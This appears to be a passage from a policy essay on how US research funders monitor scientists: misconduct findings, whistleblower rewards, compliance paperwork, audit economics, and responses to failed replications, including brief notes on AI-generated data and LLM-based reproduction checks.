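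ORI makes very few findings. It releases about ten in a typical year but released only two in 2025, the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). The article also notes staffing cuts and turnover among ORI's leaders. The table combines that year's annual report with the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) and a breakdown of the 2024 closures by the lawyers Martin and Merrill (2026).

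| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Closed before an investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Closed because the institution found no misconduct and ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
| Closed although the institution found misconduct, because ORI declined to pursue it | 43 | 82 |
| ORI findings of misconduct | 6 | 2 |

In 2025 ORI closed 82 other cases in which an institution had found misconduct, so the drop to two does not mean that scientists became more honest. ORI declined to pursue those cases because it thought a separate finding was unwarranted or the institution's own penalties were sufficient. Universities found misconduct in about two-thirds of the cases that ORI closed after an investigation, which makes them seem less negligent than their incentives would suggest. They may still be dropping awkward cases earlier, when fewer people are looking.

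Surveys suggest that fraud is much more common than any of these figures indicate. In 2009 Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, pooled 18 surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. About 14% said they had seen a colleague do it. In a 2022 survey of 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands, about 8% reported fabricating or falsifying data in the previous three years.

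The two estimates imply very different chances of detection. NIH supports roughly 300,000 researchers. If 2% of them cheat once in a 30-year career, about 200 cheat each year. If 8% cheat once every three years, about 8,000 cheat each year.

| Survey rate applied to NIH researchers | Cheats per year | Chance of an ORI finding (10 a year) | Chance of any finding (84 a year, as in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
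| 2% over a career | 200 | 5% | 42% |
| 8% in three years | 8,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

These numbers are very rough. Guilty people have good reason to lie in surveys, so the 2% is probably too low. The Dutch survey used a technique that hides individual answers behind a random element, which encourages honesty but can exaggerate rare behavior if some people misunderstand the instructions. Only about a fifth of those invited took part. Someone who cheats repeatedly is also more likely to be caught eventually. Even so, the official system is unlikely to deter a calculating cheat unless the lower survey figure is close to the truth and university penalties are severe.

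Researchers can look for fraud in published images without relying on confessions. In 2016 the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues reported on 20,621 biomedical papers that she had checked by eye for duplicated images. About 3.8% had problems, and at least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation. That makes nearly 400 suspicious papers, about as many as the findings ORI would make in 40 years at its usual rate. The comparison is partly unfair to ORI, because many of the papers came from other countries. But Bik's method could only detect reused images, so it would miss fraud such as invented numbers.

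### Who caught Eliezer Masliah?

From 2016 to 2024 the neuroscientist Eliezer Masliah directed a division of the National Institute on Aging, part of NIH, that oversaw research worth nearly $2.6 billion a year. He has coauthored more than 800 papers, many on a protein with a key role in Parkinson's disease. By November 2026 journals had retracted 32 of them, including 15 that year, according to Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026).

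Outsiders uncovered the full extent of the problem. In September 2024 *Science* reported on a dossier in which neuroscientists and image analysts had identified suspicious images in 132 of his papers, published between 1997 and 2023. At about the same time, NIH announced that it had found misconduct in two papers, after an investigation that began when ORI passed on allegations in 2023. NIH's finding covered only those two papers, and a retraction does not by itself show which author was responsible.

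The earliest of the suspicious papers was 26 years old when the allegations reached NIH. By then the work had passed many coauthors, reviewers and journal editors, and the University of California, San Diego, where Masliah had been a professor. NIH had also hired him into a job that made him a principal to thousands of other scientists. His publication record would have been a strong argument for choosing him, so undetected fraud can also make adverse selection worse.

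The delay did harm beyond the money spent on his laboratory. Researchers had cited his work more than 147,000 times, and it included experimental treatments and animal models for testing them. A retraction in 2026 cannot restore the years they spent building on a bad result.

### Paying people to report

People in the laboratory are the most likely to notice fraud early, and they have the most to lose by reporting it. A postdoc depends on her supervisor for references and probably for her salary. Universities must take reasonable steps to protect her from retaliation, but they cannot make another professor hire her.

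Under the False Claims Act, a law from the Civil War, anyone who knows that someone has cheated the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, usually between 15% and 30%. The defendant may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a case of this kind. Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst at Duke, had alleged that the university used faked data on lung function in mice to win and keep dozens of federal grants. The data came from a technician whose work attracted scrutiny after Duke discovered she had been embezzling money. Thomas received $33.75 million.

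Even a 1% chance of such a reward is worth $337,500, several years' pay for a laboratory analyst. The law also gives universities more reason to act on warnings. A dean who ignores one would otherwise risk little more than a reprimand from ORI, but under the law any employee who knew about the warning could sue, and the amount the university could owe grows with each new grant that relies on the false data.

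One very large settlement does not show what most whistleblowers can expect. Thomas's case took about six years, and someone who sues and loses may have given up a career for nothing. The prospect of millions of dollars could also attract weak accusations, or tempt people to let a fraud grow before reporting it. The law also does not help when the faked work involved no federal money.

### When an AI system makes up the data

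On August 14, 2026, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) released guidance on generative AI. The guidance does not change the rules or require institutions to write AI policies, though ORI thinks such policies may help committees decide cases. A committee cannot base a finding on an AI detector alone. ORI also encourages researchers to disclose how they used AI in papers and grant applications.

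According to the consulting firm Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an invented citation usually isn't fabrication, because fabrication concerns data or results. It could be in a literature review, where the references are the data. Disclosing the use of AI may help a researcher's defense but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Hiding the fact that AI generated or processed the data may raise suspicions of fabrication or falsification.

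For awards from December 8, 2025, NSF's definition of research misconduct covers misconduct that a person commits through other people or tools, including AI, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. A scientist can therefore be held responsible for numbers that a program made up.

If an AI system invents a data point and a scientist publishes it without checking, a committee has to decide whether the scientist made an honest error or was reckless. The decision will depend partly on what careful researchers in the field normally check, which is changing quickly. NIH (2026) reports that it has already seen occasional cases in which AI tools affected the integrity of research it supports.

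AI could also raise or lower the chance of detection. Software can search for duplicated images much faster than Bik could by eye. But a cheat who generates a new image does not need to reuse an old one, and the evidence may be in a chat history on a company's servers, where the university cannot simply collect it along with the lab notebooks.

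## What does monitoring scientists cost?

Routine monitoring takes up researchers' time and universities' money. Unlike a misconduct investigation, which usually starts with a suspicion about one scientist, it applies to everyone with a grant, so honest researchers fill in the same forms as the few who would cheat. Most of this monitoring checks how researchers spend funds and treat people and animals, not whether their results are right.

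### What a grantee must document

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the Uniform Guidance, a government-wide set of rules for federal grants. John Shaw, Harvard's senior vice provost for research, called it the "rules of the road" in an interview for *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines* (Sweet, 2026). Individual agencies add their own requirements.

Suppose a biologist has an NIH grant to test a cancer drug in mice and then in patients. The table lists the main things she and her university must document.

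| Subject | What they must do | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Keep records that support the salaries charged to the grant | She charges NIH for time spent on another project |
| Purchasing | Keep receipts and compare prices for larger purchases | She buys from a friend at a high price |
| Patients | Get an ethics board's approval and report serious problems | Patients take risks they did not agree to |
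| Animals | Get an animal care committee's approval | Mice suffer needlessly |
| Conflicts of interest | Report financial interests, generally those above $5,000 | She owns shares in the company that makes the drug |
| Foreign ties | List foreign positions and funding | Another government pays her for the same work |
| Data | Submit a plan for storing and sharing data, and follow it | Nobody else can check or reuse the results |

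University staff do much of this work, but they still need her to supply the facts.

Some of these rules have little to do with a conflict between funder and scientist. The ethics board, for example, protects the patients from NIH as well as the biologist, since both might want the trial to finish quickly.

### Why auditors check the receipts

A university that spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year must hire an independent auditor for a Single Audit. The audit covers all its federal awards, so each agency doesn't have to send its own accountants. The auditor examines the university's financial controls and tests a sample of transactions. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and fraud from inside federal agencies, also audit universities. They choose what to audit and can recommend that an agency recover money.

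If the biologist buys a $40,000 microscope, an auditor may check whether she compared prices, bought it during the grant period and used it for the project. The auditor will not check whether the images she took with it are real, so a laboratory that fakes its images can still pass an audit.

This is partly because auditors are accountants, and a receipt is much easier to check than an experiment. A grant also pays for effort rather than a particular result, so the spending is one of the few things an outsider can verify. The congressmen who asked Powell's colleagues about printing and coffee were also outsiders who could check spending more easily than research.

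The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Monitoring of External Research Can Be Improved* (2025) that NIH did not consistently track unused money or act when financial and progress reports were late. NIH staff oversaw about 65,000 awards worth roughly $35 billion in 2023, according to CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. A late report still takes the researcher time to write, but it gives the funder very little if nobody follows up on it.

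### Do researchers really lose 40% of their time?

The most quoted figure on compliance burden comes from a 2012 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that looks for ways to reduce paperwork. From January to March, the partnership surveyed scientists who had led federally funded projects in the 2010–11 academic year. Of its 119 non-federal members, 99 took part. It received 13,453 responses, a rate of 26%, and 12,816 of these had complete data. A 2005 survey had covered 6,295 investigators, according to a summary republished by Loma Linda University (2015).

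The survey asked investigators how they divided their time on federal projects between active research and related tasks. On average, they spent 42.3% of that time on the related tasks, the same figure the National Academies give for the earlier survey. The share rose to about 44% in a 2018 survey.

This is a share of research time, not of the working week, so a professor who spends 25 hours a week on federal projects would spend about 10½ of those hours on these tasks.

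Compliance accounts for only part of the 42%, because *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) counted proposal writing and progress reports along with managing money, staff and approvals. Scientists write proposals to compete for grants, and would still have to if grants came with no rules. In the survey cited by Gross and Bergstrom, proposals took 19% of research time. If the same share applied here, proposals would make up nearly half of the 42%, leaving about 23%. This is only a rough guide, because the two surveys covered different people.

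The remaining 23% would still overstate the burden of monitoring. A laboratory whose funder made no demands would also have to hire staff, order supplies and plan the care of its mice. Some of the paperwork comes from universities, which add their own rules to the federal ones to be safe. The figures also rely on memory, and people who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer.

Advocates often ignore this. *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, attributes the whole 40% to uncoordinated, duplicative or inconsistent rules, a claim the surveys don't support.

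But the figure leaves out everyone else who works on compliance, including grant accountants, ethics board members and research security staff. So although it overstates the time researchers lose to federal rules, it may understate the total cost of those rules.

The burden also varies by field. The National Academies note that investigators outside physics and mathematics reported heavier workloads, which makes sense because research in those two fields rarely needs approval from an animal care committee.

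### Fifty-three ways to cut the paperwork

In September 2025 a National Academies committee led by Alan Leshner published *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*. The committee set out 53 options rather than firm recommendations because it thought most of the problems had no single best solution. The options cover seven areas, including grant management, misconduct, conflicts of interest, research security and work with people or animals.

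Three principles run through them:

- agencies should use the same rules and forms where they can;
- requirements should depend on how likely and how serious a harm is;
- technology should do more of the routine work.

The first principle would save time without weakening oversight. A researcher with grants from three agencies may have to report the same outside job in three formats, and the government learns nothing from the third form that wasn't in the first. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Downsizing vs. Streamlining*, 22 of the 53 options deal with this kind of fragmentation.

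Little seems to have changed since. The committee revived an old proposal for a research policy board inside OMB, which would examine new rules before agencies imposed them. *Simplify Research Regulations* (Leshner and Helman 2025) points out that Congress authorized the board in 2016, but nobody ever created it. NIH did move to common federal forms for researchers' biographies and other funding in January 2026, but had planned this before the report came out. The response in *Issues* adds that simplifying rules takes expert staff with the authority to do it, which is a problem when agencies are losing people.

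OMB's proposed grants rule would mostly add oversight. AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule, notes in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that OMB could not quantify the rule's cost. While Congress blocks the rule, other agencies are writing parts of it into their own policies. Knott's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that more than 100 organizations complained to Congress about this in November. NSF has since removed the provisions of its draft policy that rested only on OMB's proposal, according to AIBS. If other agencies go ahead, researchers could face less consistent rules than before.

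### Who pays for compliance?

Universities pay compliance staff largely out of indirect costs, the part of a grant that covers shared expenses such as buildings, computing and administration. Each university negotiates its rate with the government. At a rate of 50%, a project with $200,000 in eligible direct costs brings in up to $100,000 more for indirect costs. *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that some universities have rates of 60% or more, and that any university may charge at least 15%.

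A university that can pass its overhead costs on to the government has less reason to keep them down, and the government cannot easily tell which costs were necessary. In 1991, after a scandal over Stanford University's overhead charges, which included depreciation on a yacht, the government capped the administrative part of universities' overhead rates at 26% of direct costs.

But once a university reaches that cap, the government can impose new rules on it without paying for them. If a rule requires the university to spend another $300,000 a year on compliance staff, the university must find the whole amount itself, and the government has little reason to ask whether the rule is worth $300,000. The hours researchers themselves spend on compliance are even easier to overlook, because they do not appear in any agency's budget.

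In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay every institution a flat rate of 15% for overhead. The Departments of Energy and Defense and NSF then announced similar caps. On the project above, overhead would fall from $100,000 to $30,000, although the university would still have to follow the same rules. A flat rate gives universities a strong reason to economize, but they might do so by cutting the staff who check for fraud.

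Courts blocked all four caps. On January 5, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against NIH, according to Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026). The court found that the cap violated language Congress had put in the health department's spending laws every year since 2018 and was inconsistent with the department's own regulations. The administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court and dropped its appeals in the other three cases, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026).

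As of early December 2026, universities still have their negotiated rates, but the White House is trying to lower them. Its 2027 budget request includes the 15% cap. OMB's proposed rule would not change the rates, but it would direct agencies to prefer institutions with lower ones when applications are otherwise equal. It would also require agency approval before grants could pay for journal subscriptions or publication fees. The Senate's 2027 spending bills would keep the rates negotiated for 2024, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, but Congress has not passed the bills.

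University associations have proposed a replacement called the FAIR model, which would account for overhead more precisely and, they argue, more transparently. OMB worries that the model could increase payments to large institutions and be just as complicated as the current system. Both could be right, since careful accounting might show that research costs more than the government now pays.

### How a new duty arises

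Research security is one area where monitoring has grown. NIH had long told researchers to disclose their financial interests, but its policy did not specify that these included foreign ones. In December 2020 GAO recommended that NIH make this clear and also cover non-financial conflicts, such as a second job at a foreign university. GAO's Candice Wright explained in Federal News Network's *GAO worried foreign adversaries are getting their hands on NIH-funded discoveries* that NIH then changed some of its forms.

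By October 2026 there was much more to check. GAO's *Research Security* compared NIH's practices with 15 federal requirements on disclosure, foreign recruitment programs, training and information sharing. NIH had implemented 14 and was working with other agencies on the last, which requires some institutions to certify that they run a research security program.

GAO still found a large gap. NIH relies mostly on what researchers and universities report about themselves, and generally does not look beyond its required pre-award checks unless someone makes an allegation. Foreign interference often involves ties that people have not disclosed, so a form that asks about those ties mainly collects information from people who are not hiding any.

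From 2017 through 2025, NIH received 697 allegations of possible foreign interference. It found disclosure violations in 264 cases, and NIH or the researcher's institution acted in 223 of them, for instance by barring someone from working on a grant. That is about 29 cases a year among tens of thousands of awards. The true number could be much higher, because NIH rarely looks without an allegation. Most of these violations may also be less alarming than "foreign interference" suggests, since a researcher can break a disclosure rule by leaving out a visiting professorship.

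GAO recommended that NIH manage these risks better, and considers it important for NIH to work out when it needs extra controls, such as verifying disclosures. Under this risk-based monitoring, NIH might, for example, compare the disclosures of researchers in sensitive fields with the employers and funders named in their papers, and apply no extra controls to most other grantees.

Most of the allegations NIH has received concern China, so a system that relies on crude warning signs could investigate people for their names or birthplaces. GAO has separately told five research agencies to assess whether their safeguards against such discrimination work. An undisclosed job is a fairer and probably better warning sign than a scientist's nationality.

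Each of these steps was reasonable, but together they created a lot of new work. GAO's job is to find gaps, but universities have to spend the hours filling them. In *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026), the Association of American Universities warns Congress against adding requirements that duplicate existing ones. The association has an interest in the matter because its members would do the extra work, but its concern is valid.

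### When is an audit worth its cost?

Economists study this question as costly verification. In 1979 Robert Townsend modeled an investor who can learn how a business has done only by paying to check. Checking every time is wasteful. The best contract in his model is an ordinary loan, in which the owner pays a fixed amount and the investor checks only when the owner claims to be unable to pay.

A research funder cannot use quite the same contract, but it can use the same reasoning. An audit pays for itself when

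p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that something is wrong, d is the chance that the audit finds it, L is the loss the audit would then prevent or recover, and c is the audit's cost.

Suppose a funder has 1,000 grants, and researchers have misspent $100,000 on each of 20 of them. An audit costs $5,000 and has an 80% chance of catching any misspending on a grant. Auditing a grant is worth the cost only if the chance of misspending on it is above 6.25%, and the average chance is 2%.

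Now suppose that 100 of the grants have warning signs, such as late reports or odd transfers between accounts, and that those grants account for 12 of the 20 problems.

| Whom the funder audits | Audits | Cost | Expected recovery | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | $5,000,000 | $1,600,000 | −$3,400,000 |
| Only grants with warning signs | 100 | $500,000 | $960,000 | +$460,000 |
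| Those, plus a random 5% of the rest | 145 | $725,000 | $992,000 | +$267,000 |

The random audits lose $193,000, but the funder may still want them. If it audited only grants with warning signs, a cheat could avoid scrutiny by filing reports on time. The random audits would pay for themselves if they deterred two more cases of misspending. The funder can also use them to check how well its warning signs predict misspending.

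Audits also take up the time of the people being audited. If each audit takes $5,000 worth of the university's time, the total cost doubles, and auditing the 100 suspicious grants loses $40,000. A funder that considers only its own budget will therefore audit too much.

A funder may also audit too little where problems are rare but serious. GAO found that NIH does not proactively audit specific security requirements for human genomic data, such as encryption. A leak of this data cannot be undone, because people cannot change their genomes. If a leak did $5 million of damage, a $5,000 audit would be worthwhile even if only one laboratory in 800 had a problem.

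### The abuse that nobody counts

Targeted audits look better than universal paperwork on these figures, but the figures include only detected problems. Routine rules may do most of their good by preventing problems, such as improper purchases, which can't be counted if they never happen.

A short form can be worthwhile even if it prevents little misspending. If each of NIH's roughly 300,000 researchers spends an hour a year on a form, and an hour is worth $80, the form costs $24 million a year. It breaks even if it prevents 240 cases of $100,000 misspending a year, or one for every 1,250 researchers. A basic rule about keeping receipts could quite plausibly prevent that many.

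It is much less plausible that a fortieth form would be worth its cost. Forty forms would take each researcher a full week and cost $960 million a year, and the later ones would mostly deter abuses that earlier ones had already made difficult. Agencies usually defend each rule separately, so they rarely have to justify the total.

Financial checks can also uncover scientific fraud by accident, as in the Duke embezzlement case. Someone who steals money may well fake research too, and theft is easier to prove.

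Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the best-known case against relying on such checks in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they check whether an organization has systems for checking it. The organization then builds systems that are easy to audit. Sometimes these systems have little effect on the work, and staff treat them as a ritual. In other cases they change the work, because staff put their effort into what auditors can measure.

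Effort reports are a good example of ritual monitoring. A biologist may think about one grant in the shower and another on the train, then certify months later that 30% of her effort went to the first. An auditor can check that she signed the form and that the figure matches the payroll, but nobody, including the biologist, knows whether the figure is true.

Paperwork could do more harm by taking the place of judgment. An NIH program officer who spends the morning chasing late forms has less time to read what the scientists found. A funder may also feel reassured by a clean audit, even though the auditor never looked at the science. Power's argument is hard to test because nobody knows how program officers would otherwise use the time, but a funder could at least stop collecting reports it doesn't read.

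## What did funders do when published findings failed to replicate?

Auditors check how grant money is spent, not whether the findings are correct, so funders mostly relied on publication to show that the science was sound. Reviewers approved the project, other reviewers approved the paper, and the paper helped the scientist win the next grant. In the 2010s researchers began repeating published studies in large numbers, and about half of the results did not replicate.

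Failed replications were harder for funders to deal with than fraud. Funders can bar researchers who commit fraud, but most of the studies that failed to replicate probably came from honest researchers using ordinary methods, and they had passed every existing check. Funders had also been rewarding researchers for findings that often did not hold up.

Funders and journals responded by setting rules for how to do research, making researchers commit to a plan in advance, asking them to share data, and paying for replications. The evidence is strongest for committing to a plan in advance, but it is not conclusive.

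### How many findings held up?

In the early 2010s the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results only 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). The drug companies Bayer and Amgen had already reported lower rates for promising findings they tried to repeat, mostly in cancer research. Bayer could confirm 25% and Amgen 11%, according to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021). Neither company revealed much about which studies had failed or how it had tested them, so outsiders could not tell why those studies had failed.

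Errington and colleagues did similar work publicly, planning to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer papers, but they completed only 50, from 23 papers. Many papers left out details of the method, and some authors did not share their data or materials. The data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for just four of the 193 experiments, according to Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*.

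The largest project is SCORE, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. Its 865 researchers examined social science papers from 2009 to 2018 (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). As part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in fields from economics to education.

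| Project | What it repeated | Share that replicated | Typical effect, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 39% | About half as large |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments | 46% of effects | 15% as large |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | About 40% as large |

These percentages are only roughly comparable because the projects defined success differently. The cancer figure also includes original experiments that found no effect, which replicated more often (80%) than the positive findings (40%).

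Shrinking effects matter as much as failures to replicate. In SCORE, the typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. These correlations account for about 6% and 1% of the variation in an outcome, so a teaching method that looked modestly useful in the original study would look nearly useless in the replication.

It can be hard to decide whether a study replicated. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 ways of deciding, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. A reanalysis by López-Nicolás (2026), *Evaluation of replication success*, concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide. Combining each pair and correcting for bias in the original gave evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, but the estimated effects were much closer to the replication's than to the original's. Many of these findings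 are therefore probably exaggerated rather than false.

### How honest research produces false findings

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Each study has a 50% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. The researchers will get 50 correct positive results and 45 false ones. If journals publish only positive results, 47% of the published findings will be false even though nobody did anything wrong.

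Now suppose that researchers try several analyses and report the one that works best, which raises the chance of a false positive to 20%. They will get 180 false results and still about 50 correct ones, so 78% of published findings will be false. A small study also tends to detect a real effect only when luck makes it look large, so even real effects will usually look smaller when somebody repeats the study.

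SCORE found signs of both problems. In a sample of 200 papers, 90% of the claims were statistically significant, far more than researchers should expect if they test uncertain ideas and report whatever they find. SCORE also had at least five independent analysts reanalyze the data from each of 100 papers. About 74% of these analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% produced nearly the same estimate. A researcher who wants a particular result can therefore sometimes get it through the choice of analysis, perhaps without noticing.

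Running five analyses and publishing only one is a mild and common form of moral hazard, because the funder never learns about the other four.

### Do the failures just reflect different settings?

A replication can also fail because the second study differs from the first in an important way. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American politics that showed people President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama, who is no longer president, or the current president. Either choice could change the result even if the original finding was correct. In a cancer laboratory, a new batch of antibodies or mice from another supplier might also change the result.

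Different settings surely explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them. If settings were the main cause, some effects should grow in replication while others shrink. But the replication found a smaller effect than the original for 80% of the SCORE papers and for 92% of the positive effects in the cancer project. In 2018 the psychologist Richard Klein and colleagues tested the idea more directly by repeating 28 psychology findings with 125 groups of people in 36 countries and territories. About half of the findings replicated, and those that failed mostly failed everywhere.

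The original researchers may have happened to test the effect under the conditions where it was strongest. If so, the effect would nearly always be weaker when the study was repeated elsewhere, and the original finding would be true but narrow. That should still worry a funder, because a teaching method that works only in the school where it was invented is not much use to an education ministry.

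### Rules for how to do the research

Since 2016 NIH has asked applicants to explain how they will make their work rigorous. A biologist who wants to test a cancer drug in mice has to discuss the weaknesses of earlier studies, describe an unbiased design, consider whether male and female mice might respond differently, and explain how she will confirm that her cells are correctly labeled. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) notes that the changes apply to all its peer-reviewed funding.

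NIH changed the rules for everyone, so it has no comparison group for judging whether the new rules worked. Reviewers also see only what the biologist promises to do, and NIH is unlikely to visit her laboratory to check whether she assigned the mice at random.

The best test of this kind of rule comes from a journal, *PLOS ONE*. In 2015 it randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research into two groups and asked the authors in one group to fill in a checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines, which set out what a paper on animal experiments should report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) examined the 672 papers that the journal accepted.

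No paper complied fully with the checklist. The typical paper met 37% of the relevant items without the checklist and 40% with it. Only one of the 38 items clearly improved. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions rose from 52% to 74%. Only 19% of papers in each group reported blinding, which does much more to prevent bias than describing living conditions does. Blinding means that the person measuring the results does not know which animals got the treatment. The checklist also added three days to the typical manuscript's time in the editorial office.

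The checklists may have done so little because nobody at the journal compared them with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues note that reporting improved significantly after ten Nature journals made authors complete a different checklist when revising their papers, although those journals did not assign it at random. A funder that adds a page on rigor to its application form but never checks what grantees do afterward probably just adds to the compliance burden.

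### Committing to a plan in advance

Suppose a useless heart drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, such as strokes or blood pressure. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks like a success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If researchers have to name their main outcome before they see any results, the chance that a trial of an ineffective treatment will appear to succeed stays at 5%. Trial registration requires them to name it in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, so anyone can later compare it with what they publish.

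*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements that NIH's heart institute had supported. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

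The later trials also suggest a possible cause. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have looked successful.

But registration was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with better alternatives, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out that there were fewer good new heart drugs to test. The earlier trials also more often measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because among trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes, roughly half of the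 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of about 20 later ones.

Registration only helps if researchers do it. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of earlier studies, estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. A funder is in a stronger position than a journal to enforce registration because it can refuse to pay for an unregistered trial. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, only 36% of registered trials from 2007 had posted results, though this was up from less than a quarter in earlier years. The typical delay in posting fell from 29 months for the 2007 trials to 10 months for trials from 2020, although the later figure may be too low because the slowest trials had not yet reported.

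Registered reports take the idea further. The journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and commits to publishing the results however they turn out, which removes much of the temptation to hunt for a positive result. The cancer replication project used this approach, as *The challenges of replication* (2017) explains.

In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Many of the registered reports were replications, which people may choose to do because they doubt the original. But even among those that tested new ideas, only about half had positive results. In another 2021 study, by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues, researchers who read both kinds of paper rated registered reports as more rigorous and about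 equally creative.

Researchers chose the format themselves in both studies, so some of the difference may come from who uses it. Registered reports are good for testing a claim, but a researcher who is still looking for a claim to test needs to be able to change course, as Powell told Congress in 1884. A funder could reasonably require a fixed plan for a drug trial without requiring one for exploratory work.

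### Sharing data and code

If a researcher publishes the data and code, anybody can check the calculations. Since 2023, NIH has required most of the researchers it funds to have a plan for sharing their data.

Few researchers keep a promise to share data if nobody enforces it. In 2022 Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers in which the researchers had said they would share it on request. Only 7% did. SCORE could obtain the data for just 24% of the 600 papers it checked.

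SCORE researchers reproduced the published result at least approximately for 91% of papers when they had the original data and code, but for only 38% when they had to rebuild the data set from public sources such as the census. Researchers who share their data and code may also be more careful, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.

Newer papers are more likely to have data available, but many still can't be fully reproduced. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes articles from 2024 and 2025 in *Psychological Science*, a leading journal. The final data set was fully available for about 75% of them. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from that data set, but only 28% from the raw data. Problems often arose in the steps between the two, such as deciding which participants to exclude. A funder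 that asks only for the final data set won't see those decisions, which are among the easiest ways to nudge a result.

Checking calculations is getting much easier. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to rerun the published data and code for 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be minor, so this does not mean that 78% of the articles are wrong, but few people had checked them for discrepancies before.

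Open data cannot show that a finding will recur, because a chance result in a small sample will come out the same every time someone reruns the code. SCORE found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a funder cannot use one as a substitute for the others.

### Paying for replication

Researchers have good reasons to avoid replication. Journals and hiring committees prefer new findings, so a successful replication adds little to a CV. A failed one may offend somebody who will later review the replicator's grant application. Most of the benefit goes to other researchers, who avoid building on a bad result. In a survey cited by Errington and colleagues, more than 75% of biologists said they had failed to replicate another laboratory's work, but very few such failures reach a journal.

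A funder gets much of the benefit of a replication, because it pays for later projects that build on the finding. The Dutch research council, NWO, started a pilot program for replications in 2016 with €3 million, which would pay for 30 replications if each cost €100,000. NIH has supported replications since its 2024 budget year through its Replication to Enhance Research Impact Initiative, which covers laboratory research and new technology. NIH also plans to do more to help researchers share negative results. These programs are too small to have changed the overall replication rate much, and are more useful for checking particular findings.

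That information can be very valuable before an expensive trial. Errington and colleagues describe how an institute that studies ALS, a fatal nerve disease, retested more than 100 potential drugs that had seemed to slow the disease in mice. None worked. Eight had already gone into clinical trials, where they failed. Those trials involved thousands of patients and cost millions of dollars.

Suppose a funder has 20 promising drugs, of which ten work, and a clinical trial costs $10 million. Testing all 20 costs $200 million, or $20 million for each working drug. Suppose also that a replication in mice costs $500,000 and confirms 80% of the real effects and 5% of the false ones. If the funder replicates all 20 findings first, it will spend $10 million on replications and take eight or nine drugs to trial. The total falls to $95 million, or about $12 million for each working drug.

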